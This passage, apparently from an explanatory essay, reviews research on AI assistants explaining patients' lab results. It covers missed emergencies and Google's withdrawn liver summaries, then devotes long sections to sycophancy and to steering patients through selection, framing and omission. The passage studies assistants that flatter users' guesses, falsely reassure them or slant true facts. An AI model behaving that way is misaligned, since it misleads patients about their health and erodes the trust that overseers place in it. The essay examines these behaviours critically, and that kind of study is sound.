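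Errors also occur when the assistant has the full report. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) lists mistakes that disqualify an answer, including using the range for the wrong sex, mixing up years, treating high HDL as bad or low HDL as good, raising an unwarranted alarm and giving false reassurance. In its test, a single AI agent misclassified a value's status three times, and a team of agents that divided up the work did so seven times. The single agent also made one calculation error and gave false reassurance once, while the team did neither. The counts are too small to rank the two designs, but they suggest that adding agents doesn't reliably prevent basic errors.

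The right answer can also depend on the country. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested models on current Australian clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a funded vaccine. The models scored between 51.5% and 92.7% unaided, and their error rates ranged from 0% to 9.6% when they were given the relevant clause. On five immunization questions for which the guideline gives no directive, the models gave one in 82% of answers. A patient in Sydney who was given the American rule would find many American web pages confirming it.

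### Google's summaries of liver tests

In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found a case where general information about lab values could have misled readers. Google showed an AI Overview at the top of the page when people searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" or asked the same question about liver function tests. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), The Guardian found that these summaries gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the reader's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.

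Experts called this dangerous because someone with serious liver disease could compare a result with the listed numbers, conclude it was normal and skip follow-up care. Suppose a summary gives 7 to 55 as the range for ALT, a liver enzyme, and a woman's result is 48. Her lab may set the upper limit for women near 35. Even her lab's range could mislead her, because some people with advanced liver scarring have normal enzyme levels.

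Google removed the summaries for those two searches. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. This reply doesn't really answer the critics, who objected mainly to missing context. But it counts against the idea that the summaries went wrong because good sources were lacking, and the literature on liver tests is too large for a data void to explain the problem.

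After Google removed some AI Overviews, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust found that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still brought up the same kind of summary, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Journalists and a charity caught the error, and there is no sign that any readers of the summaries did. The investigation established what Google displayed, but not how many readers acted on it.

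The charity, now called Liver UK, announced in November that it had signed an open letter to Kanishka Narayan, the UK's Minister for AI (Liver UK, 2026). The signatories call for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patient safety. Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* gives the number of signatories as 115.

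### How accurate assistants are on their own

Early versions of ChatGPT were poor at laboratory medicine. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* describes a study by Munoz-Zuluaga and colleagues in which ChatGPT answered 50.7% of 65 questions correctly and gave incomplete or partly correct answers to another 23.1%.

Newer systems do much better. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026) gave 100 textbook cases to three assistants through the assistants' consumer websites. Two specialists scored the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

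| | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis fully agreed with the reference answer | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| At least one clearly unsafe recommendation, or one clearly against guidelines | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Multiple-choice questions right | 96% | 95% | 94% |

Patients will often get worse answers than these. Each case came with the history, examination findings and first test results neatly written up, and the researchers told the assistants to reason at the level of a senior resident and to admit uncertainty. The cases come from a published book that may have been in the models' training data. The bar for "unsafe" was high, so an answer that wasn't rated unsafe could still have delayed care or left something out. But the book's cases were chosen to be instructive, and most real panels with one odd value are easier. All three assistants are also about a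 year old, so newer ones may do better.

Researchers have seldom tested how well AI explains lab reports. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined the questions in public benchmarks for health AI and found lab results in only 5.2% of them. Text copied from medical records, such as a pathology report, appeared in 0.6%. Data from wearable devices, such as step counts, were more than three times as common as lab results.

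### What changes when people use the assistant

The best-known evidence that a good model can fail when patients use it is a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out, such as being a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

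When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group, who weren't given a model. The models alone were right about what to do in 56.3% of cases, compared with about 43% for people with or without a model.

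The transcripts show that relevant conditions were missed at two stages. First, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of conversations, largely because users left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, about half of the models' good suggestions never reached the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 39% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

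Some errors came from the models themselves. Two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room. One model gave a British user part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

All three models are now obsolete, and participants described symptoms they had read about rather than felt. A patient who pastes in a lab report also avoids some of the first loss because the model receives all the numbers, though she may still leave out her diuretic and last year's results. The second loss is less likely to have disappeared, since it depends on people as much as on models.

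A newer trial suggests that assistants can recover much of the missing information by asking for it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study in which 13,917 Fitbit users discussed their real symptoms with an AI agent between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned users to five versions of the agent. One let the user lead, as most consumer assistants do, and the other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis. Those four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. It made no detectable difference whether they followed a standard medical questionnaire or chose their own questions.

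For 517 users who had reported a diagnosis from a health care provider, Breda and colleagues also had clinicians read the conversation and list up to five possible causes. The AI's lists were significantly more likely than the clinicians' lists to include the reported diagnosis. However, the clinicians could not examine the patients or ask their own questions, which gave the AI an advantage. The trial measured whether the AI was right, whereas the Oxford trial measured what people concluded. A better list helps users only if they pick the right item from it.

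### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study published in Nature Medicine a month later as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 short cases and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding someone who played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was.

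The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool did well on moderately urgent cases, but rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) adds that it recognized classic emergencies such as stroke, but that its misses included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Lab results help reveal this condition, typically by showing a high anion gap and low bicarbonate, the opposite of the Friday patient's results.

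Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% figure comes from only 64 answers about four cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. The test also required the tool to choose among four lettered options and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team gave the basic version of each case to six other leading models, varying the wording and the answer format.

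| Who answered, and how | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, 16 versions of each case, lettered options | 52% |
| Six other models, original wording, lettered options | 17% |
| Six other models, a patient's wording, lettered options | 21% |
| Six other models, a patient's wording, free answer | 50% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers told the patient to get care the same day. Graders counted this as a miss because the patient should have been told to go to the emergency department immediately. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to go further depended on something the patient had to check or report. A doctor on the phone might also give conditional advice, but a frightened person alone at night may not carry out the check.

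Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that it would have done better in ordinary conversation. The tool's own published answers to the basic version of the four cases include one miss in four. The 52% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often people with emergencies get bad advice. The evaluation does show that the tool could miss an emergency, and that it became much more likely to recommend less urgent care when someone in the story downplayed the symptoms.

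### What patients gain

Without AI, many patients would have no explanation of their results. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a systematic review, notes that most portals show results with little context, which often leaves people confused or anxious, and that people with low health literacy struggle most.

AI summaries can help patients understand their test results. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a study in which 1,815 volunteers read reports of lung scans and then plain-language versions written by AI. They understood the findings better and felt less anxious with the AI versions. Sohn Lab's *AI-Generated Summaries Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports* reports that the benefit was greatest for people who reported lower English and health literacy. Everyone read the original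 first, so some of the gain may have come from reading about the same finding twice.

The volunteers also became more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling the doctor that day. Waiting avoids an unnecessary call when the summary is right, but when the summary is falsely reassuring, a patient who waits doesn't make the call that would have exposed the error.

User satisfaction does not show whether an AI explained a test result correctly. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, 131 adults tried an assistant built into a portal's results page, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. The study did not measure whether the assistant's explanations were correct, and most participants would have had no way of knowing.

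### From a wrong answer to a lasting false belief

An error does lasting damage only if the user believes it and nobody later corrects it. The number of lasting false beliefs is therefore a product:

lasting false beliefs = readings × share wrong × share of those believed × share of those never corrected

In a hypothetical example, an AI interprets 1,000 lab results and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 50 wrong answers. If users believe 80% of those answers, 40 people hold a false belief. If half of those people never learn of the error, 20 false beliefs last.

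These inputs are assumptions, but not implausible ones. Five percent is at the top of the range that Ulutaş and Pekmezci found for unsafe recommendations, and well below the share of diagnoses that were not fully correct. In the puzzle experiments by Cameron Jones and colleagues, about nine in ten people who were unsure and got no feedback took the assistant's answer, though the Oxford participants ignored many suggestions. In KFF's poll, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a provider. Seeing a provider doesn't guarantee a correction, because the provider may never learn what the assistant told the patient.

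A competing source doesn't change how many wrong answers the AI gives. Depending on when users see it, it can reduce the share of wrong answers they believe, the share that are never corrected, or both.

| | Share wrong | Share believed | Share never corrected | Lasting false beliefs per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 5% | 80% | 50% | 20 |
| Doctor's note appears beside the result | 5% | 40% | 50% | 10 |
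| Doctor explains the result on Tuesday | 5% | 80% | 10% | 4 |
| Both | 5% | 40% | 10% | 2 |
| More accurate assistant, no second source | 1% | 80% | 50% | 4 |

On these figures, a doctor who reliably explains the result four days later does as much good as cutting the assistant's error rate by four-fifths. But the explanation comes too late if the patient has already acted on an error, for example by stopping a drug.

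The chain includes only the harm from wrong answers. If users also disbelieve 20% of the 950 right answers, 190 people lose the benefit of a correct explanation, far more than the 20 left with a false belief. Making patients more suspicious of every answer could easily do more harm than good. They need a way to doubt the wrong answers in particular, such as checking with a doctor who knows their history.

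Reading the assistant's reasoning closely is a weak substitute for a second source. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain their answers to 100 medical exam questions, then blanked out the steps one at a time and asked again. The models changed their answer only about 10% of the time. Much of a sensible-looking explanation may therefore have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and a patient who finds no fault in it learns little about whether the answer is right.

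### False reassurance and false alarm

People are more likely to discover some errors than others, which the chain does not account for. If an assistant wrongly alarms a patient, the patient will probably call a doctor, who can correct the mistake, but a patient who is wrongly reassured has no reason to call.

Suppose that 25 of the 50 wrong answers falsely alarm users, the other 25 falsely reassure them, and users believe 20 of each kind (80%). If doctors eventually correct 90% of these 20 false alarms, two remain. If only 30% of the 20 false reassurances are discovered, 14 remain. The assistant made both errors equally often, but most of the remaining false beliefs are reassuring. An AI company that learned about errors from complaints would hear mainly about the false alarms.

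People's own judgment adds to this imbalance. Participants in the Oxford trial tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with or without a model's help, so a reassuring answer matches what they were already inclined to think.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on advice to patients and found that, by default, they were poor at matching their advice to the urgency of the case. A short added instruction made them more willing to recommend care. Several then missed fewer patients who needed it, but they could also send more patients to a doctor unnecessarily. A 20-test panel flags 64% of healthy people, so an assistant that referred everyone with a flagged result would fill clinics with healthy people and lengthen the wait for the sick. Patients might also learn to ignore its warnings.

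Whether false reassurance or a false alarm is worse depends on the result. For the Friday patient, false reassurance would probably do no harm before Tuesday, as long as she still speaks to her doctor. With early ketoacidosis, a delay of a few hours can be dangerous. False alarms also do harm, including a weekend of fear and sometimes an unnecessary invasive test.

### Whether expertise protects against wrong answers

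A doctor who reads an assistant's answer has a firm prior belief and the knowledge to judge an argument, which the patient lacks. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how far this protects doctors. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own. The researchers told them not to consult anyone or anything else, and never told them whether CORA was right.

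The physicians benefited on average, with accuracy rising from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But when a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases (65%).

Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the source passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage could concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians evidently found it hard to tell such passages from ones that did establish it.

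The last comparison is based on 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad passages at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model than today's best.

Even so, the physicians gave up a right answer about 35% of the time. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, undergraduates who were nearly certain of a right answer and got no feedback gave it up 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the assistant's record. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the students' assistant argued with them while CORA only displayed an answer and some text, and nobody measured how sure the physicians were. But the physicians' figure is high enough to show that expertise offers only partial protection, at least when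 the expert has no one else to consult.

Doctors' use of AI also weakens the assumption that a doctor will later correct a patient's mistake. A doctor who consults a system similar to the patient's may see the same wrong answer, with a plausible source attached, and pass it on. The patient would then be more confident in the error than before, even though the two sources were not independent.

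## Sycophancy when the user has only a guess

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with what a user says or implies, even when this makes the answer less accurate. It seems to require the user to have an opinion. If the Friday patient has no idea what an anion gap is, the assistant apparently has nothing to agree with.

But people without a settled view often have a guess, and they tend to put it in the question. The patient could ask "What does a low anion gap mean?", which doesn't include a guess. Or she could ask "Could this be my thyroid?", perhaps because a friend has a thyroid problem. If the assistant then explains how a thyroid problem could account for her results, it restates her guess in an expert's language. This looks like independent confirmation, although the idea came from her.

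### Why agreement looks like evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this can make people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. In their account, the assistant doesn't have to say anything false. The process has four steps:

1. The user sees some initial evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells the assistant.
2. The assistant replies with examples or facts that fit the hypothesis, instead of a fair sample of what is true.
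3. The user doesn't know how the assistant chose them, so she counts them as fresh evidence and becomes more confident.
4. She continues the conversation with the same hypothesis, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose someone has to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. She thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any three even numbers". The second is correct, but she suggests the first, and the assistant offers 8-10-12 as another example of the rule.

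If the game uses only even numbers from 2 to 20, eight sequences fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second. An assistant that picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule would be 125 times as likely to show 8-10-12 if that rule were the first one. Someone who assumes random selection should therefore become more than 99% sure of the first rule. But the assistant chose an example to suit her guess. It would have shown her something like 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing about the rule and should still be 50% sure. A random sequence such as 14-2-8 would have ruled out her guess.

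This person updates her belief correctly given a false assumption about where the example came from, so she isn't engaging in wishful thinking. A user who knew the assistant was choosing examples to suit her would discount them, but an ordinary conversation gives little sign of this.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations leave a group's average belief unchanged. Imagine 100 users who each give a 30% chance to the right explanation and 70% to a wrong one. If 30 of them guess the right explanation and 70 guess the wrong one, each hears support for their own guess. With enough examples, nearly all of them become certain of it. The average belief in the right explanation is still 30%, but about 70 people are now sure of the wrong one.

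### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this account on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence that followed the true rule. The researchers varied the AI's instructions for choosing this sequence.

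| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them ended with the wrong rule. Those who saw random sequences found the correct rule five times as often. They also became much less confident, which was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of them were still wrong.

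A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to validate them enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but was not told which sequences to show. In this group 11.8% found the rule, about twice the default rate. With roughly 100 people per group, the difference is only about six people, but it suggests that the choice of examples did more damage than the praise.

The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting groups could be due to chance. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating, perhaps because they found it frustrating, though this probably can't explain a fivefold gap. The default chatbot also may not have been responding to each person's guess. A model might show 8-10-12 to anyone because tidy sequences are common in its training data, which would affect the user in the same way but would not be sycophancy.

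The game came close to posing a question on which users have no competing source, but the stakes were low. The median participant finished in under six minutes, and participants had no reason to care about the rule.

### The same mechanism in a lab-result conversation

The following conversation is invented. The Friday patient has been tired lately, and she thinks there is about a 10% chance that her thyroid explains her odd values. She asks the assistant, "Could this be my thyroid?" It says yes, it could, because an underactive thyroid often causes tiredness. She mentions that her skin has been dry, and the assistant says dry skin is another common symptom. When she asks about her carbon dioxide, it explains that a severely underactive thyroid can slow breathing, which can raise bicarbonate.

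All three statements are true. Suppose she treats each as twice as likely to come up when her thyroid is the cause as when it isn't. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, so her belief goes from 10% to 47% in three short answers.

Suppose she had asked about her kidneys instead. Kidney disease can also cause tiredness and dry skin, and the kidneys regulate bicarbonate, so the assistant could have supported that guess just as easily. Its three facts are therefore weak evidence for a thyroid problem in particular, and her belief should have stayed close to 10%.

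The assistant should have asked whether she takes a diuretic, which is a more ordinary explanation. It should also have told her that a metabolic panel doesn't measure thyroid hormones, which require a separate blood test. Her doctor can order that test on Tuesday. Until then, she has no way to notice that the assistant chose its facts to fit her question.

### Novices who don't notice

One small experiment tested sycophancy on people with some knowledge of a subject but many gaps. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to fix faulty models with the help of two chatbots, one much more likely to validate misconceptions than the other. Each student used both chatbots, for 10 to 15 minutes apiece. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the other.

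Before and after each task, the students rated 12 statements about it on a scale from certainly false to certainly true. Both neutral and wrong initial beliefs became more accurate with the less sycophantic chatbot but showed no clear change with the more sycophantic one. For people without a firm view, much of the harm from sycophancy may be that they miss a correction they would have accepted.

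Only seven of the 24 students described a difference in agreeableness between the chatbots. Some blamed themselves, saying they had asked uninformed questions. However, the researchers had told the students to write down hypotheses before they started, because open requests for help revealed little of what the students believed. Novices who don't write down hypotheses first may give an assistant less to agree with.

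### Trust in an assistant that agrees

Larger experiments show that sycophancy can also increase trust in the assistant. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

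In three experiments, 2,405 people considered a personal conflict and received either a sycophantic AI response or one that disapproved of their behavior. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the other AI, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also rated the sycophantic AI as more trustworthy, by 6% to 9% depending on the measure, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

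Someone who has quarreled with a friend usually has a firm view of who was right, so these results don't show how sycophancy affects a user who has only a guess. The friend is also a competing source. Because every participant heard either approval or disapproval, the experiments can't separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral responses, but found that people often read them as approval.

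The result on trust may matter more for uncontested questions. A patient may give an assistant's next answer more weight partly because it agreed with her last time. In one of the experiments, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as objective. Users may be especially likely to see an assistant as objective when they ask about a blood test, though nobody in the study asked about one.

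### A study in which sycophancy didn't change more minds

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found much weaker effects in November. They had 200 Americans discuss three policy proposals, including a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics, with GPT-5.4-mini. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the model. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

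When a simulated user repeatedly pressed the versions to accept false claims, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Yet participants changed their opinion ratings about equally often whichever version they used, in 36% to 39% of discussions, and the average change in confidence didn't differ detectably between versions.

This is evidence against large effects on opinion, but how often people changed their ratings is a poor measure of what sycophancy does. If an assistant mainly reinforces what people already think, the change should appear in how strongly they believe it. People became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default. This result is uncertain, because the overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain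 corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

The comparison with the default is also less informative because the default was already quite sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of test questions, while a neutral model would agree on about half. The study found little effect on opinions about work schedules and plastic bags, which most adults have some experience with. It doesn't show what happens when someone has only a guess about a question of fact.

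Naveed and Fain also found that people gave the accuracy-first version lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than any other version. The model's tone changed along with its willingness to disagree, so either could explain the lower ratings. A company that relied on user ratings would have little incentive to choose this version.

### Whether assistants give way to a tentative guess

All of this matters less if assistants rarely give way to people who sound unsure. Researchers usually measure sycophancy by changing the view a user expresses while keeping the rest of the question the same. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, use this formula:

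sycophancy score = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user leans toward yes / share of "yes" answers when the user leans toward no)

A score of zero means the user's leaning makes no difference, and a score of 0.3 means the model says yes about twice as often when the user leans toward yes. The formula doesn't need a correct answer, so it also works for questions of opinion. Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral disputes, debate questions and comparisons between two pieces of writing. Scores generally rose as users sounded more certain, and were lowest when users expressed their leaning as a question.

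*Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), found the same pattern. The researchers wrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into matching statements. The three models they tested showed almost no sycophancy when asked plain questions, more when given statements, and the most when users said they were convinced. Sycophancy was lower on medical topics than on hobbies or relationships.

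Tentative guesses also have less influence on questions of fact. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein gave 14 models 42,000 questions with short, checkable answers and added a user's suggestion in 21 wordings. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" swayed the models least, whether X was right or wrong. "We think the answer is X" swayed them most, cutting accuracy from about 57% to 28% when X was wrong. Claiming to be an expert, or admitting not to be one, made almost no difference. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) similarly found that models agreed with wrong opinions at about the same rate whether the user claimed beginner or advanced knowledge. So if a patient says she knows nothing about blood tests, that probably won't make a model less likely to agree with her wrong guess about her results.

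In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), by contrast, Parikh found that 103 of 106 models agreed more often with a tentative user than with a confident one when asked to confirm personal choices, such as what to name a cat. On average, the models agreed 68% of the time when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, maybe?", 41% when the sentence ended in "right?", and 48% when the question was neutral.

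Much of the conflict probably arises because the choices had no right answer and "maybe" makes a weaker claim, which is easier to accept. When Parikh asked instead whether the user should go with Luna, adding "maybe?" raised agreement by only 3.6 points over the neutral question. Newer models may also have learned to resist the word "right?" in particular. Nearly all of them agreed more, by 24 points on average, when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking.

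The weaker claim can mislead the lab patient too. If she asks "Could this be my thyroid?", the accurate answer is almost always yes, since a thyroid problem is possible. An evaluator would find no error or flattery in that answer, but the patient may hear it as confirmation. Low sycophancy scores on tentative questions therefore don't show that the answers leave users appropriately confident in their guesses.

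Assistants are also more likely to adopt some guesses than others. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models conform more to a wrong suggestion when it is plausible, and even more when they are uncertain. A thyroid problem is a plausible cause of tiredness, and a model is often uncertain about questions that fall in a data void.

### Giving in to the user and learning from her

An assistant shouldn't ignore what users say. If the patient says she takes a diuretic, a good answer has to change. Her guess may also carry information, for instance if she suspects her thyroid because her mother and sister both have thyroid disease.

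Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that giving in to a user's false belief is one case of in-context updating, which is generally useful. They gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, factual questions and a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. The results changed little when the model expected only a private grader, rather than the user, to see the answer, which counts against the idea that the models were mainly seeking approval.

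Models that resisted users' suggestions tended to resist good information too. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had initially got wrong, so Opus 5 missed useful corrections as well as avoiding errors.

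Shapira and colleagues then changed individual weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in two small open models. Setting 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero made each model much less sycophantic and left its general abilities largely intact. But it also made the models less responsive to credible sources, even when those sources were right. When the researchers searched separately for the weights that supported learning from credible sources, about a third were the same as those found in the sycophancy search. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviors depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

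A company therefore can't safely judge a model by its sycophancy score alone. A model that never defers to a patient's guess may also overlook the detail that makes her case unusual. The finding might not extend to flattery or to taking sides in a quarrel, since Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same weights caused those behaviors.

### Whether weak prior beliefs make sycophancy worse

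Assistants probably endorse a user's wrong guess less often than a wrong conviction, at least on questions of fact, but endorsing a guess can raise the user's confidence more. Someone who is 95% sure can gain at most five points of confidence when an assistant agrees, while the thyroid patient gained 37. Suppose an assistant supports 20% of wrong guesses and 50% of wrong convictions, and its support adds 30 points of confidence to a guess and three to a conviction. The average increase is then 6 points for people with a wrong guess and 1.5 for people with a wrong conviction.

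Those figures are invented, but assistants would have to defer far more to convictions than to guesses to reverse the result. People who have only a guess also lose more when an assistant fails to correct them, because they would have been more willing to accept the correction. Assistants are therefore probably less sycophantic toward a guess than toward a conviction, but their sycophancy probably does more harm to the beliefs of a user who is guessing. Sycophancy should hardly matter when users ask an open question and reveal no guess, although an assistant can still influence their beliefs in ways that don't depend on what they think.

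No experiment has directly tested whether sycophancy has a greater effect on people who have only a guess. As in a test of competing sources, researchers could teach a random half of the participants about an unfamiliar subject, in this case invented medical conditions. They would then give everyone a case and a hint about its cause, right for some people and wrong for others, and have them ask an assistant about it in their own words. Half would see the assistant's reply to their own question, and the other half would see its reply to someone given a different hint about the same case. If replies to people's own questions raised confidence in wrong causes more than the swapped replies did, the assistant's tailoring would be responsible. Comparing the taught and untaught groups would show whether tailoring affects people more when they have only a guess.

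## Steering by selection, framing and omission

An assistant can steer users without making a false statement, through the facts it includes, stresses and leaves out. Steering pushes everyone who asks in the same direction, whereas the direction of sycophancy depends on what each person already thinks. A sycophantic assistant tells patients more about whichever organ they already suspect, such as the thyroid or the kidneys.

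In a single answer, steering can look just like sycophancy or an ordinary error. The difference appears across many answers. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to have an operation, and a fair answer would put the case for it at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The answer each person gets is roughly:

answer = fair answer + steering + (sycophancy × the person's own leaning) + random error

In this example, steering adds 5 points to everyone's answer. A sycophancy of 0.2 adds 4 points for someone who leans 20 points toward the operation and subtracts 4 for someone who leans 20 points against it. Random errors shift each answer by up to 10 points either way. If equal numbers of people lean each way, sycophancy and random errors nearly cancel out over 1,000 answers. The average is then about 55, which is 5 points higher than it would be without steering.

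Some errors also push everyone the same way, as when an assistant gives every woman the men's range for a liver enzyme. But anyone who looks up the range can show that the number is wrong. It is much harder to prove that an answer is slanted when every statement in it is true.

### Two true answers about one wrist

Suppose a patient has mild carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure on a nerve in the wrist makes the hand numb. She asks an assistant about her three options, which are surgery, a steroid injection and a wrist splint. These are two invented answers:

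| | Answer that leans toward surgery | Answer that leans toward a splint |
|---|---|---|
| First | Surgery is a short operation, usually under local anesthetic, and gives most people lasting relief. | A splint worn at night is cheap, carries very little risk and helps many people with mild symptoms. |
| Second | A steroid injection can help, but symptoms often return. | A steroid injection can bring relief within weeks. |
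| Last | Some people also wear a splint at night. | Surgery is possible too, but recovery can take weeks and some people have pain around the scar. |

Every statement in both answers is accurate. The first answer leaves out the recovery time and the fact that doctors usually try a splint first in mild cases. The second leaves out how often surgery works. A patient who knew nothing about wrists would probably form a different preference depending on which answer they read.

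Every answer has to put something first, so leaning toward one option isn't necessarily a fault. For a mild case, the second answer is closer to usual medical advice. An assistant that gave everyone the first answer would steer them toward surgery.

An answer can also steer readers through its wording alone. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite research in which people rated a treatment as more effective when told it had a "50% success rate" than when told it had a "50% failure rate". They also cite studies in which physicians were more likely to choose surgery when they saw survival rates instead of mortality rates, so expertise evidently doesn't remove the effect.

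### Who or what can cause a tilt

A developer can use training to tilt a model's answers. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of the US public. OpenAI models trained on human feedback tended to answer more like liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans than models without that training did. This is evidence that training can change the opinions a model expresses, but not that OpenAI wanted this result.

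*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives and intent as separate questions. If training rewards a system for getting a certain response from people, the system can have an incentive to influence them even if no one planned it.

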